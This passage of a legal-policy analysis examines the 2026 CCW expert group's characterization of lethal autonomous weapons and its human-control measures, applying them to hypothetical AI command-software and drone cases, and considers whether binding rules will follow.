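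An early 2026 commentary on the website Just Security states that the process "stopped" with the change of US administration in 2025. No official source seems to confirm or deny this, but circumstantial evidence supports it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reviews the diplomacy of 2025 in detail and describes no meeting of the endorsing states. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, February 2026) refers to training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration, and suggests that another group of states take it over.

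The United States has also pulled back from related efforts. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2025, and two months later it declined to join a summit declaration on the subject, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported. There is no public sign that it has withdrawn its endorsement of its own Political Declaration, or that it still asks other governments to sign.

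If the working groups have stopped, the declaration has lost its main way of becoming more precise. The endorsers had promised to refine the measures or add new ones. A working group could have proposed, for instance, that "appropriate" oversight of command software includes senior approval of any order lasting more than a day.

### Shared practice or American policy?

Supporters of the declaration argued that armed forces will adopt AI anyway and need to learn from one another how to do it safely. They never presented the declaration as a set of prohibitions. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, not to impose American ones. The Pentagon demonstrated its online Responsible AI Toolkit at the plenary, but Mortelmans said the United States could also learn from other countries, such as Ukraine,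 which has wartime experience. Stewart valued having a forum where governments could discuss their difficulties privately.

A representative of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, was much more critical, calling the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. Later events do little to support the prediction that the declaration would undermine that effort. The November text is expressly without prejudice to talks elsewhere, and Austria, which endorsed the declaration, led its working group on oversight in the same year that it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

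The complaint that the declaration codifies existing US policy is better founded. Depp writes that the February version essentially restated American documents. Steene and Jenks, who set out to promote the declaration, trace its measure D on unintended bias to a Pentagon principle with almost the same wording. The United States therefore had to do little to comply beyond what its own rules already required.

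The declaration could require much more of a government that has no procedure for testing or reviewing military AI. But those governments mostly have small armed forces and are unlikely to put 200 armed drones under one program soon. They also stood to gain most from the exchanges that seem to have ended. Depp concedes that talks among states that already agree do little to change behaviour, and urges Washington to bring in undecided states. Before the plenary, The Blaze quoted a critic who dismissed the exercise as "information sharing not policymaking" and complained that the countries with the most worrying military AI would not attend.

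## Does the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon cover AI command software?

The Political Declaration applies to almost every military use of AI, so it makes no difference there whether command software counts as a weapon. The question matters in Geneva because the expert group deals only with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The limits in its September 2026 text apply to command software only if the software is part of such a system. Paragraph 25 describes which systems count as LAWS. On its most natural reading, it covers software that chooses targets within a class and sends armed drones to strike them without further approval, but not software whose proposals an officer accepts or rejects one at a time.

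According to Digital Watch, the parties to the CCW set up the group in 2016, and it has met every year since. Its last mandate gave it 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. States adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the group wanted a description of LAWS that would stay useful for years.

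### What paragraph 25 contains

The opening sentence of the Geneva definition, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

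Three sub-paragraphs qualify the sentence:

- Sub-paragraph (a) contains a profile rule and a named-target exception. Under the profile rule, a system remains a LAWS even if a human designed it, programmed it or determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under the named-target exception, it is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".
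- Under sub-paragraph (b), a LAWS remains one even when somebody uses it in a way that kills nobody, for instance to destroy an object.
- Sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to change the description later or to exclude certain types of system.

Diplomats call paragraph 25 a "working characterization" and avoid the word "definition". As Pakistan told the group, the paragraph does not prohibit, permit or require anything. The duties are in other paragraphs, such as those on human control, but they apply only to systems that paragraph 25 covers.

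The wording changed a good deal in the last nine months. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, had no exception for named targets and mentioned loss of life only in a sub-paragraph.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Functionally integrated technological components" | Components "operating together" |
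| Ability | "Can" identify, select and engage | "Can" | "Capable of" |
| Loss of life | Only in a sub-paragraph | Only in a sub-paragraph | Also in the opening sentence |
| Human who does not intervene | An operator "in the execution of these tasks" | A human "operating the system" | A human being "operating the system" |
| Named-target exception | None | Specific target or group of targets | Specific target or specific group of targets |

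Some of these changes came very late. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a separate paper from the chair on paragraph 25 dated 31 August, the first day of the final week. According to the UN transcript for 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch asked delegates not to discuss the paragraph yet because it might still change.

### "A combination … operating together"

If each of the 200 drones in the standing-order case counted as a separate weapon, perhaps none would be autonomous, because software on a server chooses their targets. So the answer may depend on whether the server and the drones form one system.

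On the morning of 31 August, delegates argued about which components the definition should cover. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia asks for wording that covers systems whose parts sit in separate units, and gives target selection and command and control as examples of such parts. France reads the draft the same way, saying the components may or may not share one physical space. Weapons often depend on large amounts of outside information, and Israel does not want the sources of that information to become part of the weapon. It proposes counting only a weapon's "integral" components. The United States dislikes the term "functionally integrated" and suggests wording under which the system as a whole, not any one component, identifies and engages the target.

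The phrase "operating together" was a compromise by the chair, In den Bosch, who told the group that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old wording and only avoids a term that delegations understood differently.

Sari doubts this. In Sari's reading, the older drafts counted a component as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station might send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. The US military's dictionary has a similar test. It defines a weapons system as one or more weapons plus the equipment, services and personnel required for self-sufficiency, according to NIST's *Weapons System*, which reproduces the entry. Components can operate together even if the weapon doesn't require all of them.

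Sari's main example is a network of sensors, software and weapons in which the roles change. One day a ground radar finds a vehicle, a server classifies it and a drone attacks. The next day another drone's camera finds the vehicle, and a different server handles the remaining steps. Under the September wording, the parts that make up the autonomous weapon change from day to day, and people may not be able to list them in advance. Sari adds that "capable", read literally, could cover any component that might help find a target, which could make that component subject to legal review as part of a weapon.

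The point about changing networks is convincing. The further point reads "capable" too broadly, because grammatically the combination itself must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weather station, for example, does not become a LAWS, or part of one, merely because someone could later connect it to a weapons battery.

The disagreement between Sari and the chair does not affect the standing-order case. Without the server, the 200 drones could not identify or select anything, so the software is necessary for the functions that paragraph 25 lists. It would belong to the system under the December wording, the September wording and probably even Israel's "integral". The disagreement matters for equipment less directly involved in selecting targets, such as a surveillance aircraft that sends video to the server and to many other users.

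### "Capable of"

China, India and Israel wanted the paragraph to cover only systems designed for the purpose, though India said this was not a red line. Israel argued that definitions of weapons usually refer to design because it shows the intended use. Norway replied that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", and Switzerland warned that the change would draw attention away from what a system can do.

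The group had a precedent in the CCW's Protocol III, which restricts incendiary weapons and defines them as those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus shells burn people badly, but states can argue that the protocol does not cover them because their main purpose is to make smoke. India acknowledged that the word "primarily" had caused disputes, and In den Bosch made clear that Protocol III was not a model to copy.

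On 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, the chair read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. Delegations had discussed proposals for a design test but had not accepted them.

The difference between a design test and a capability test matters more for command software than for drones. Few people would dispute that a loitering munition is a weapon, but a company could honestly sell the same program as a planning tool, a logistics tool and a way to direct attacks. Under a design test, a government could cite the sales brochure to argue that the program isn't a weapon. A capability test requires the government to look at what the program can do once an armed force has connected it to weapons.

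The paragraph does not make clear how much work a system could need to gain the capability and still meet the definition. Almost any drone with a camera could choose its own targets after a big enough software update. A sensible rule would count what operators can make a system do by changing a setting or an order, but not what would require engineers to write new code.

### "Identifying, selecting, and engaging"

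To meet the definition, a system must be able to do all three of the following: roughly, identify an object as a possible target, select it for attack and carry out the attack. Norway said it had made a big concession by accepting this, because it had wanted identification to be an alternative to the other two functions, not an additional requirement.

In the standing-order case, the server identifies and selects, and a drone engages. No single component does all three, but the combination does.

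South Africa, hoping to strengthen accountability, proposed that the definition require a system to "positively" identify its target. Norway objected that this would exclude the least reliable systems, which should cause the most concern. The final wording omits "positively", so command software that regularly mistakes buses for rocket launchers is still covered.

### "In a way that results in loss of life"

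Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention death, because the group's mandate concerns lethal systems. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". Austria and France replied that the laws of war have no category or definition of lethality. Norway pointed out that if a weapon counts as a LAWS only when someone dies, nobody can know whether it is one until after the attack.

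The September text mentions loss of life in the opening sentence and keeps sub-paragraph (b). Under In den Bosch's recorded understanding, the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, including the manner of the attack, so a system able to kill is covered whenever someone uses it, whatever it hits. This includes an attack on an unmanned radar, which the opening sentence alone might seem to leave out. The 200 drones carry explosives that would kill a radar's crew, so the standing order meets this test even if every radar is unmanned.

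### Who counts as having chosen the target?

The last phrase of the opening sentence, on intervention by a human being, is hard to apply without sub-paragraph (a). A commander who signs a 30-day order and a technician who launches each drone have both intervened in some sense. The December draft was clearer because its test was whether an operator intervened in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. The newer wording refers only to someone "operating the system", and a government could try to argue that launching the drones is enough intervention. Under France's explanation, however, a system remains covered if a human activates it and it then finds and attacks targets by itself.

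Under the profile rule, a system can still meet the definition when a commander has determined its set of potential targets. In the United States' view, this includes setting the criteria for what counts as a target, so a system still meets the definition if a commander authorises attacks on "artillery" and "air-defence radars". China wanted to delete the rule because it found it vague and likely to cover ordinary missiles, but In den Bosch warned that removing either half of sub-paragraph (a) would tear the text apart.

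The named-target exception was a greater threat to the scope of the text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had just urged states not to narrow paragraph 25. The ICRC thought that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A commander could then take a system outside the description by entering "tanks" as the target. Pakistan made the same argument in more detail. It said that armed forces normally define groups of targets by their characteristics, so the exception would cancel the profile rule if such a group counted as "specific". The paragraph would then not cover the weapons that had worried the expert group most, those sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time.

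The ICRC, Brazil, Norway, Austria and Switzerland preferred "group of specific targets", but Russia refused that word order and the chair kept "specific group of targets". The understanding that In den Bosch read out still gives the ICRC and Pakistan most of what they wanted. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system itself chooses what to attack comes under the profile rule, so it does not take the system outside the definition.

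That sentence is the most useful one in the record on standing authority. An authorization for "any target in these five classes" specifies only the classes, and the software selects the targets within them.

However, the chair's statement is not part of the paragraph. No delegation objected when In den Bosch invited comments, but silence late on the last day is weaker evidence of agreement than agreed text. Türkiye, the only state to speak, did not dispute the statement but said it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. If states later copy the paragraph's wording into a treaty, lawyers could cite the chair's statement as evidence of what the drafters meant, and a government that disagreed could reply that it never voted on the statement.

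### Why decision-support systems are generally outside

In an essay on the diplomacy of autonomous weapons, four SIPRI researchers concluded that the description in the group's draft at the time would not cover AI systems that only inform targeting decisions. Some people wanted the group to deal with such systems anyway, because they raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns and the group's mandate refers to technologies "in the area of" LAWS. The researchers warned that adding these systems could reopen a description that had taken years to negotiate and send the group back to the beginning.

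The essay predates the September text, but its conclusion still holds. Software that produces a list of targets does not attack anything. If the same software is connected to weapons but an officer chooses each target, the named-target exception applies. On 31 August, France said that the text does not cover a system if a human does the targeting, and Israel described this as a point of consensus.

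Critics can reply that some command software meets the capability test even if an officer has approved every strike so far. For example, the target-list software might be connected to the drones and have a "require approval" setting that an administrator can switch off in a few seconds. With the setting off, the software would select targets and send drones at them, so it already has that capability. The chair's statement seems to support the critics, since it includes any system with the relevant capability whenever somebody uses the system.

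This argument makes the named-target exception almost redundant. A system that cannot choose its own targets does not satisfy the definition's opening sentence, so it needs no exception. The exception makes sense only for systems that could choose a target but are not doing so, because people have determined the target of that attack. The better reading is therefore that the definition excludes the software while an officer decides on each target, but covers it as soon as someone switches approval off.

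The critics have a stronger case before the software enters service. Engineers test it and lawyers review it before anyone knows which setting a commander will choose in a war. Because the software can run without approval, a careful government would treat it as a LAWS at that stage. Otherwise, the government could develop every such product as decision support and change one setting after the fighting starts. Paragraph 25 does not expressly settle this question.

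The definition also leaves open how much thought an approval requires. The exception applies when personnel "determine" the target. An officer who studies the imagery and rejects a third of the proposals clearly does so, but it is less clear whether an officer who accepts 100 proposals in an hour without opening the files does. Israel described the consensus as requiring that a human "exercises judgment" and selects the target, which suggests that a click without judgment should not be enough. But the definition sets no minimum time or rejection rate, and an armed force would surely insist that clicking to approve a target counts as determining it.

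### The three cases

| | Covered? | What decides it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone case | Yes | Profile rule | The officer sends the drone after one particular vehicle |
| Target-list case | No | Named-target exception | Someone switches off approval |
| Standing-order case | Yes, on the better reading | "Operating together", and the chair's statement on classes | The commander lists particular targets |

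The drone case is the easiest to decide because the officer chooses only a target profile and the drone selects what to hit. The area is small and the flight time is short, but paragraph 25 sets no minimum for either.

A government that wanted to keep the standing-order case outside the definition would have three arguments. First, it could call the server a planning tool and the drones ordinary guided weapons, but that fits poorly with the words "operating together". Russia had also asked for the definition to cover separate command units, and nobody in the morning's debate defended excluding them in principle. Israel's concern was about inputs from outside the system. Second, the government could argue that the commander had determined a specific group, all the artillery in the rectangle, but the chair's understanding directly contradicts this. Third, it could point to the staff who watch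 the screens and can stop the fleet. They may well be operating the system, but the test is what the system is capable of, and the fleet can attack without any action by them.

By the same reasoning, older weapons such as the Patriot in auto-fire mode may also satisfy the opening sentence. Norway acknowledged that some delegations wanted to exclude close-in defence guns and fire-and-forget missiles from the definition, but saw no harm in including them because they raise few concerns about human control. It preferred to start with a broad description because it expected narrowing one later to be easier than widening it. Under sub-paragraph (c), states could still exclude these older weapons by name, and they could exclude networked command systems in the same way.

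### What stays outside on any reading

Paragraph 25 applies only to systems with at least one weapon, so it does not cover software that directs only supplies, surveillance flights or troop movements, however long the software's authority lasts. It also does not cover software that can only jam radios or shut down a computer network, unless the software can do so in a way that kills.

The paragraph also leaves out software that gives orders to people. Suppose the command program sends coordinates to a gun crew, who load and fire without knowing what is there. The program has chosen the target, and the crew has done little more than a drone would. But the program and the gun cannot engage a target without people operating the gun, so together they are not a LAWS. An armed force could therefore give software standing authority over all its artillery crews without coming under the text.

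Nuclear weapons, and software with a role in launching them, are outside the group's remit because it works under a convention on conventional weapons.

Fixed target lists create the gap closest to the standing-order case. Suppose the commander, instead of naming five classes, attaches a list of 300 particular radars, guns and depots with their coordinates, and lets the software decide for 30 days which to strike, when, in what order and with how many drones. People have determined every specific target, so the named-target exception appears to apply. But the software still decides on day 21 to strike a listed radar beside a barn where 40 displaced people are now sleeping.

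Brazil raised a narrower version of this problem, using the example of a loitering munition that is sent after a specific target and circles for hours or days while conditions on the ground change. It proposed that the exception should apply only if personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the addition, and Norway and Peru showed interest, but the understandings that In den Bosch read out on 4 September do not include it. Norway had also warned that systems with a long running time or a wide area of operation raise concerns about human control even when an operator has picked the targets, but it accepted the exception for the sake of agreement.

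## How much human control does the Geneva text require?

The September 2026 text requires "control and human judgment" in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems, but it does not require a person to approve each attack or to supervise a system the whole time it runs. Its paragraphs on control apply to the standing-order case if the command software and its drones fall under paragraph 25. The commander's 30-day order would satisfy most of those paragraphs as it stands. The order plainly lacks only one limit, a cap on the number of attacks. The December 2025 draft included that limit, but it seems to have been dropped in the final week.

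### From "interaction" to "control"

In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which use the term "human-machine interaction" and do not require human control of each weapon. This interaction could take various forms at various stages of a system's life, and the amount needed would depend on the operational context and the system's capabilities. In its report that year, the group added that human beings must apply the rules on attacks through a responsible chain of command, a point the United States recalled in the final week of talks, according to a United Nations transcript.

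According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, one of the group's chairs proposed a firmer requirement that states ensure a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, partly by placing constraints on the system. This proposal was only a possible basis for agreement. Under the 2023 report, which states did adopt by consensus, compliance with the law requires control over these weapons, but the report did not specify that the control must be human. It also listed limits on types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, for states to apply when necessary.

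Many governments had wanted the stronger phrase "meaningful human control". Ambassador In den Bosch's drafts instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and according to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft would have banned systems that operated without it. *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), from the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, reported that delegates were still debating what the phrase meant ten months later. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 no longer included the ban, but treated such control as necessary for a weapon's use and effects to comply with the law.

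*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the same draft moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made control look more like a new requirement, which the United States did not want. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 the United States refused the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* sets out the American argument that existing IHL does not require fixed standards of control and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Pakistan replied in the final week that care is a standard of conduct, not the capacity to act; a diligent commander may still have no means of stopping the system.

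### Why the order of the words mattered

The chair's April text still had the long phrase, which JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes. By July the phrase had become "human judgement and control", with a clarification that this did not mean constant direct control. At the start of the final week, In den Bosch changed the order to "control and human judgment".

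Israel supported the change because the old word order suggested continuous human control over a running system. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or activate the weapon. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Pakistan warned that if "human" describes only the judgement, a government could argue that a machine controls itself. In the same debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Finland said that the "self-control" of an autonomous weapon could abort an attack at any point before the mission ends.

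A government could use that argument in the standing-order case to present the command software as the control over the 200 drones. The chair's draft guarded against this in its next sentence, under which human beings would exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL.

That proviso caused the sharpest dispute. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by making the determination in good faith before launch, regardless of its ability to constrain the system afterwards. Norway said a determination before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reconsider when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore considered this impossible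 for air defence, where a missile may be seconds away, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not mean constant control, only that people must be able to apply their judgement to the system whenever the law requires them to make one.

Israel objected to the proviso for the opposite reason. It wanted to remove the human determination because some might read it as requiring a new decision for every use.

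The adopted text kept "control and human judgment". A week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, In den Bosch said the text requires both, specifies how people exercise them and lists measures.

### What became of the December measures

The measures matter more than the phrase because they are the closest the text comes to instructions for a commander. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep all the measures.

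| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Survived, but the reference to ethics was cut |
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Survived in substance, without figures |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Apparently cut |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | Survived, with different wording |
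| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Apparently survived |
| Defined perimeter, and military objects only | Cut before the final session |

The measure on mission parameters was sub-paragraph (d) in the draft that In den Bosch presented on 3 September, and it was still (d) in Türkiye's statement on 4 September. This suggests that the measures before it, on the chain of command, legal assessment and limits, were still in place.

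The December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Israel wanted to keep only the chain of command. China wanted to remove the passage on the system's functions because it regarded legal obligations as an internal affair. The United States preferred an assessment of the anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, which it considered always necessary. In den Bosch put the chain of command and the assessment in separate sub-paragraphs and told the group that many delegations considered the assessment essential.

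The draft's wording weakened its limits on scale somewhat. As the ICRC pointed out, the draft required only that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, not that they do so. The United States also found "can" too weak and wanted people to limit the effects as the law requires. China, by contrast, asked to keep only the limit on types of target because it found the limits on duration, area and scale too restrictive.

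Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC all asked the chair to restore the number of engagements to the list of limits, after the chair had removed it at the start of the week. Denmark welcomed the removal. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number but wanted concrete guidance. It argued that a system that needs some kind of reauthorisation after a certain number of attacks is more likely to stay within the commander's intent. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on 3 September that the paragraph on limits was essentially the 2023 report's language with some clarification. The 2023 list did not include the number of engagements, so the chair probably did not restore it.

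The measure on mission parameters is the only one aimed at a machine that enlarges its own task. The December draft barred a system from changing its parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Acheson reports that participants worried about that qualifier in January. It became "substantially" and then, on 3 September, "material", which In den Bosch considered less ambiguous. The three words seem to differ little in meaning.

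The final-week draft allowed a substantial change if a human carried it out or authorised it. Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, even an employee of the manufacturer, and asked that it be someone operating the system. Israel preferred to bar only changes that would violate IHL, since lawful updates might occur within constraints that people had set beforehand. The United States objected to the whole measure on practical and legal grounds. The measure survived, which is one of the better results for the states that wanted limits on delegation.

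The United States disliked the phrase "in a timely manner" in the deactivation measure because IHL does not set abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed neutralising a system, where feasible, once the system no longer served its military purpose. China wanted developers to build in deactivation "as needed". The measure was removed, but neither the chair's explanation on 3 September nor Human Rights Watch's later list of deletions mentions the removal.

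The July draft no longer included the restriction to military objects. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restore it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, unlike a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and may carry civilians by the afternoon.

### Testing, review and explanation

The text's other safeguards concern what people know about a system before they use it. In the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews, test systems in realistic conditions, train operators, and reduce data bias and automation bias. They should also review any modification with a significant impact on how a system chooses targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" there too, to avoid permissive interpretations.

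By July the draft also called for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC linked this to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. In den Bosch tried to save the terms on 3 September by explaining what each meant in this context, but they were dropped before the text was adopted. According to the chair, the text still requires that the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances "can be understood".

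Losing the duty of traceability matters for command software. Suppose that on day 21 the server sends a drone to a field hospital. If the system were traceable, investigators could reconstruct what each sensor reported and why the server chose that target. Without that duty, a state could comply with the text and still be unable to explain the strike. The remaining requirement concerns people's general understanding of the system, and a state might meet it with test results and a manual.

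The wording on legal reviews became stronger, changing from "should" to "must", though the chair revised it on 3 September to allow for states' different obligations.

### Who wanted the deletions

In an article published after the talks, Human Rights Watch listed four losses: references to design and development, the reference to international law beyond IHL, the reference to ethical considerations, and the four terms on predictability and explanation. It named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening the text.

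The reference in the second item is narrower than before, but it may cover somewhat more than IHL. In den Bosch described the adopted standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase close to one that the United States had proposed. Norway understood that phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

States other than the two that Human Rights Watch named also pushed to weaken the text. Israel asked for the paragraphs on control to refer only to IHL and proposed deleting the words on ethics. China wanted to narrow both the legal assessment and the limits on scale. Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute.

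On the morning of 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph that would have barred states from making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

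### How states read the result

Shortly before the text was adopted, Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It also understands the measure on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating duties that a state already has.

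Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but Norway, Denmark, Bulgaria and Canada had also accepted that the law does not always require direct control. Even the ICRC told the group that control was not a new standard, though it disagrees with Türkiye about what existing law requires. It says users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which is much more than signing an authorisation.

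States also disagreed on whether the measures are compulsory. Israel, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Finland and Australia treated the list, or parts of it, as tools to use where circumstances call for them. Egypt, Pakistan, Belgium and the ICRC wanted a minimum that always applies. Norway called the chair's opening words to the list clever because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording helped the group reach consensus, but it lets a commander who skips a measure argue that the circumstances did not require it.

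The following week, Russia went further, telling the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide on its forms and methods, according to the United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, but it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations.

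The ICRC had set out its requests in August, before the last round of deletions. Apart from the limit to military objectives by nature, its main request was a ban on systems designed or used to target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It nevertheless called the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty talks.

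### Does the standing order break any surviving measure?

A named commander signs the order, so there is a responsible chain of command. Before the commander signs, a legal adviser can assess what the law requires and what effects the strikes will probably have. The order limits the targets to five classes, the duration to 30 days, the area to 2,400 square kilometres and the scale to 200 drones. If staff can recall the fleet or switch it off, the order also meets the measure on deactivation.

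Under the measure on mission parameters, the software needs a human's authorisation to continue into day 31 or to add supply lorries to its targets on the grounds that they often travel with artillery. But the commander gave the software the task of deciding which radar to attack, when, and with how many drones. On Türkiye's reading, the original authorisation covers all those choices.

It is harder to say whether some changes alter a mission parameter. Suppose the software requires 90% confidence before it attacks, misses many launchers, and lowers its own threshold to 75%. The target classes, dates and boundaries stay the same, but the danger to civilians grows. A government could deny that the threshold is a mission parameter. A careful commander would write the figure into the order so that only a person could change it.

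The order's weakest part is its legal assessment, which may be out of date long before day 30. Under Israel's reading, limits set before use can still be enough. Under Norway's reading, people must reassess the situation as it changes and be able to act on the result, so the commander would need staff who follow events in the area and can withdraw a target. Norway's reading still wouldn't require anyone to approve each strike.

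Ireland had raised this problem, warning that a long time could pass between a human judgement and a weapon's effects. The United States responded by proposing a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the system and intervene, "to the extent feasible". In den Bosch did not mention this measure when explaining the next draft. The measure would have suited the standing order well, although a commander could argue that staff cannot feasibly monitor 200 drones at once.

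The July draft also prohibited using systems whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". This might rule out the order in a populated district. However, the ban depends on existing law, and the draft does not settle the dispute among lawyers about how far ahead a commander can judge an attack.

On the permissive reading, one prior authorisation can therefore satisfy every surviving measure. On the stricter reading, it does so only if people keep watching and can intervene. The drone case satisfies the measures more easily because the flight is short and the area is small. The measures do not apply to the target-list case, which falls outside paragraph 25.

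### Why limits without numbers are hard to breach

A breach of a duty to limit duration is hard to show, since any end date is a limit. A commander who wrote "one year" and "the whole front" would still have specified a duration and an area. Only an order with no end date or boundary would clearly breach the text, and few military staffs would draft one. The ICRC noted that the measures set no maximum area or period, although it cited this as a reason not to weaken them further.

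The CCW has set numerical limits before, in its amended protocol on mines. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance, at least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An engineer can test a batch of mines against those figures, but could not run a similar test for a duty to restrict the "scale of the operation".

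There is a reasonable case against a single time limit for all autonomous weapons. A month of operation may be harmless for a system that guards an empty stretch of sea but reckless for one that searches a town. A single limit would therefore either prohibit lawful uses at sea or allow almost any use in a town.

States could have avoided that choice by requiring each commander to set a limit on attacks and seek approval again on reaching it. Norway's argument for limiting the number of engagements supported this approach. The standing order has no such limit, and because the drones are reusable, the commander might have had to set it at 6,000. The December draft would not have forbidden that number, but a superior or legal adviser who saw it could have asked how anyone had judged 6,000 attacks in advance.

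## Will the rules on autonomous weapons become binding?

The September 2026 text does not bind any state, and it cannot become law for several years. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave the expert group until 2028 to turn the text into an instrument, but they did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding. Even if it becomes a treaty protocol, it will bind only the states that ratify it.

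### A veto for every party

The CCW's parties decide by consensus rather than by voting. A decision passes if nobody formally objects, so one government can block what the other 127 want. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office criticises this practice, arguing that consensus has gradually shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

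The same rule attracts the major military powers because it prevents other states from outvoting them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel belong to the CCW, but none of them joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. According to a United Nations transcript, South Africa, South Korea and India argued in September 2026 for keeping the talks in Geneva, partly because the CCW brings such states together.

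A state can avoid being bound by a CCW protocol without vetoing it, because each protocol binds only the parties that separately consent to it. Russia could therefore let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and decline to ratify it. By blocking the protocol instead, Russia also stops other states from setting a standard under the CCW that they could use to criticise its conduct.

Governments can also veto procedural decisions. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and the meeting's president said he had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short.

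Article 8 of the convention allows a conference to consider a new protocol if a majority of the parties agree. Panama raised this option in September, citing a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so a majority probably could not adopt one alone.

### The ban on blinding lasers

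Consensus has produced a binding prohibition before. In October 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, which also bans transferring them. The protocol is often cited as a ban on a weapon that no one had yet used in war. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They include the United States, Russia and China.

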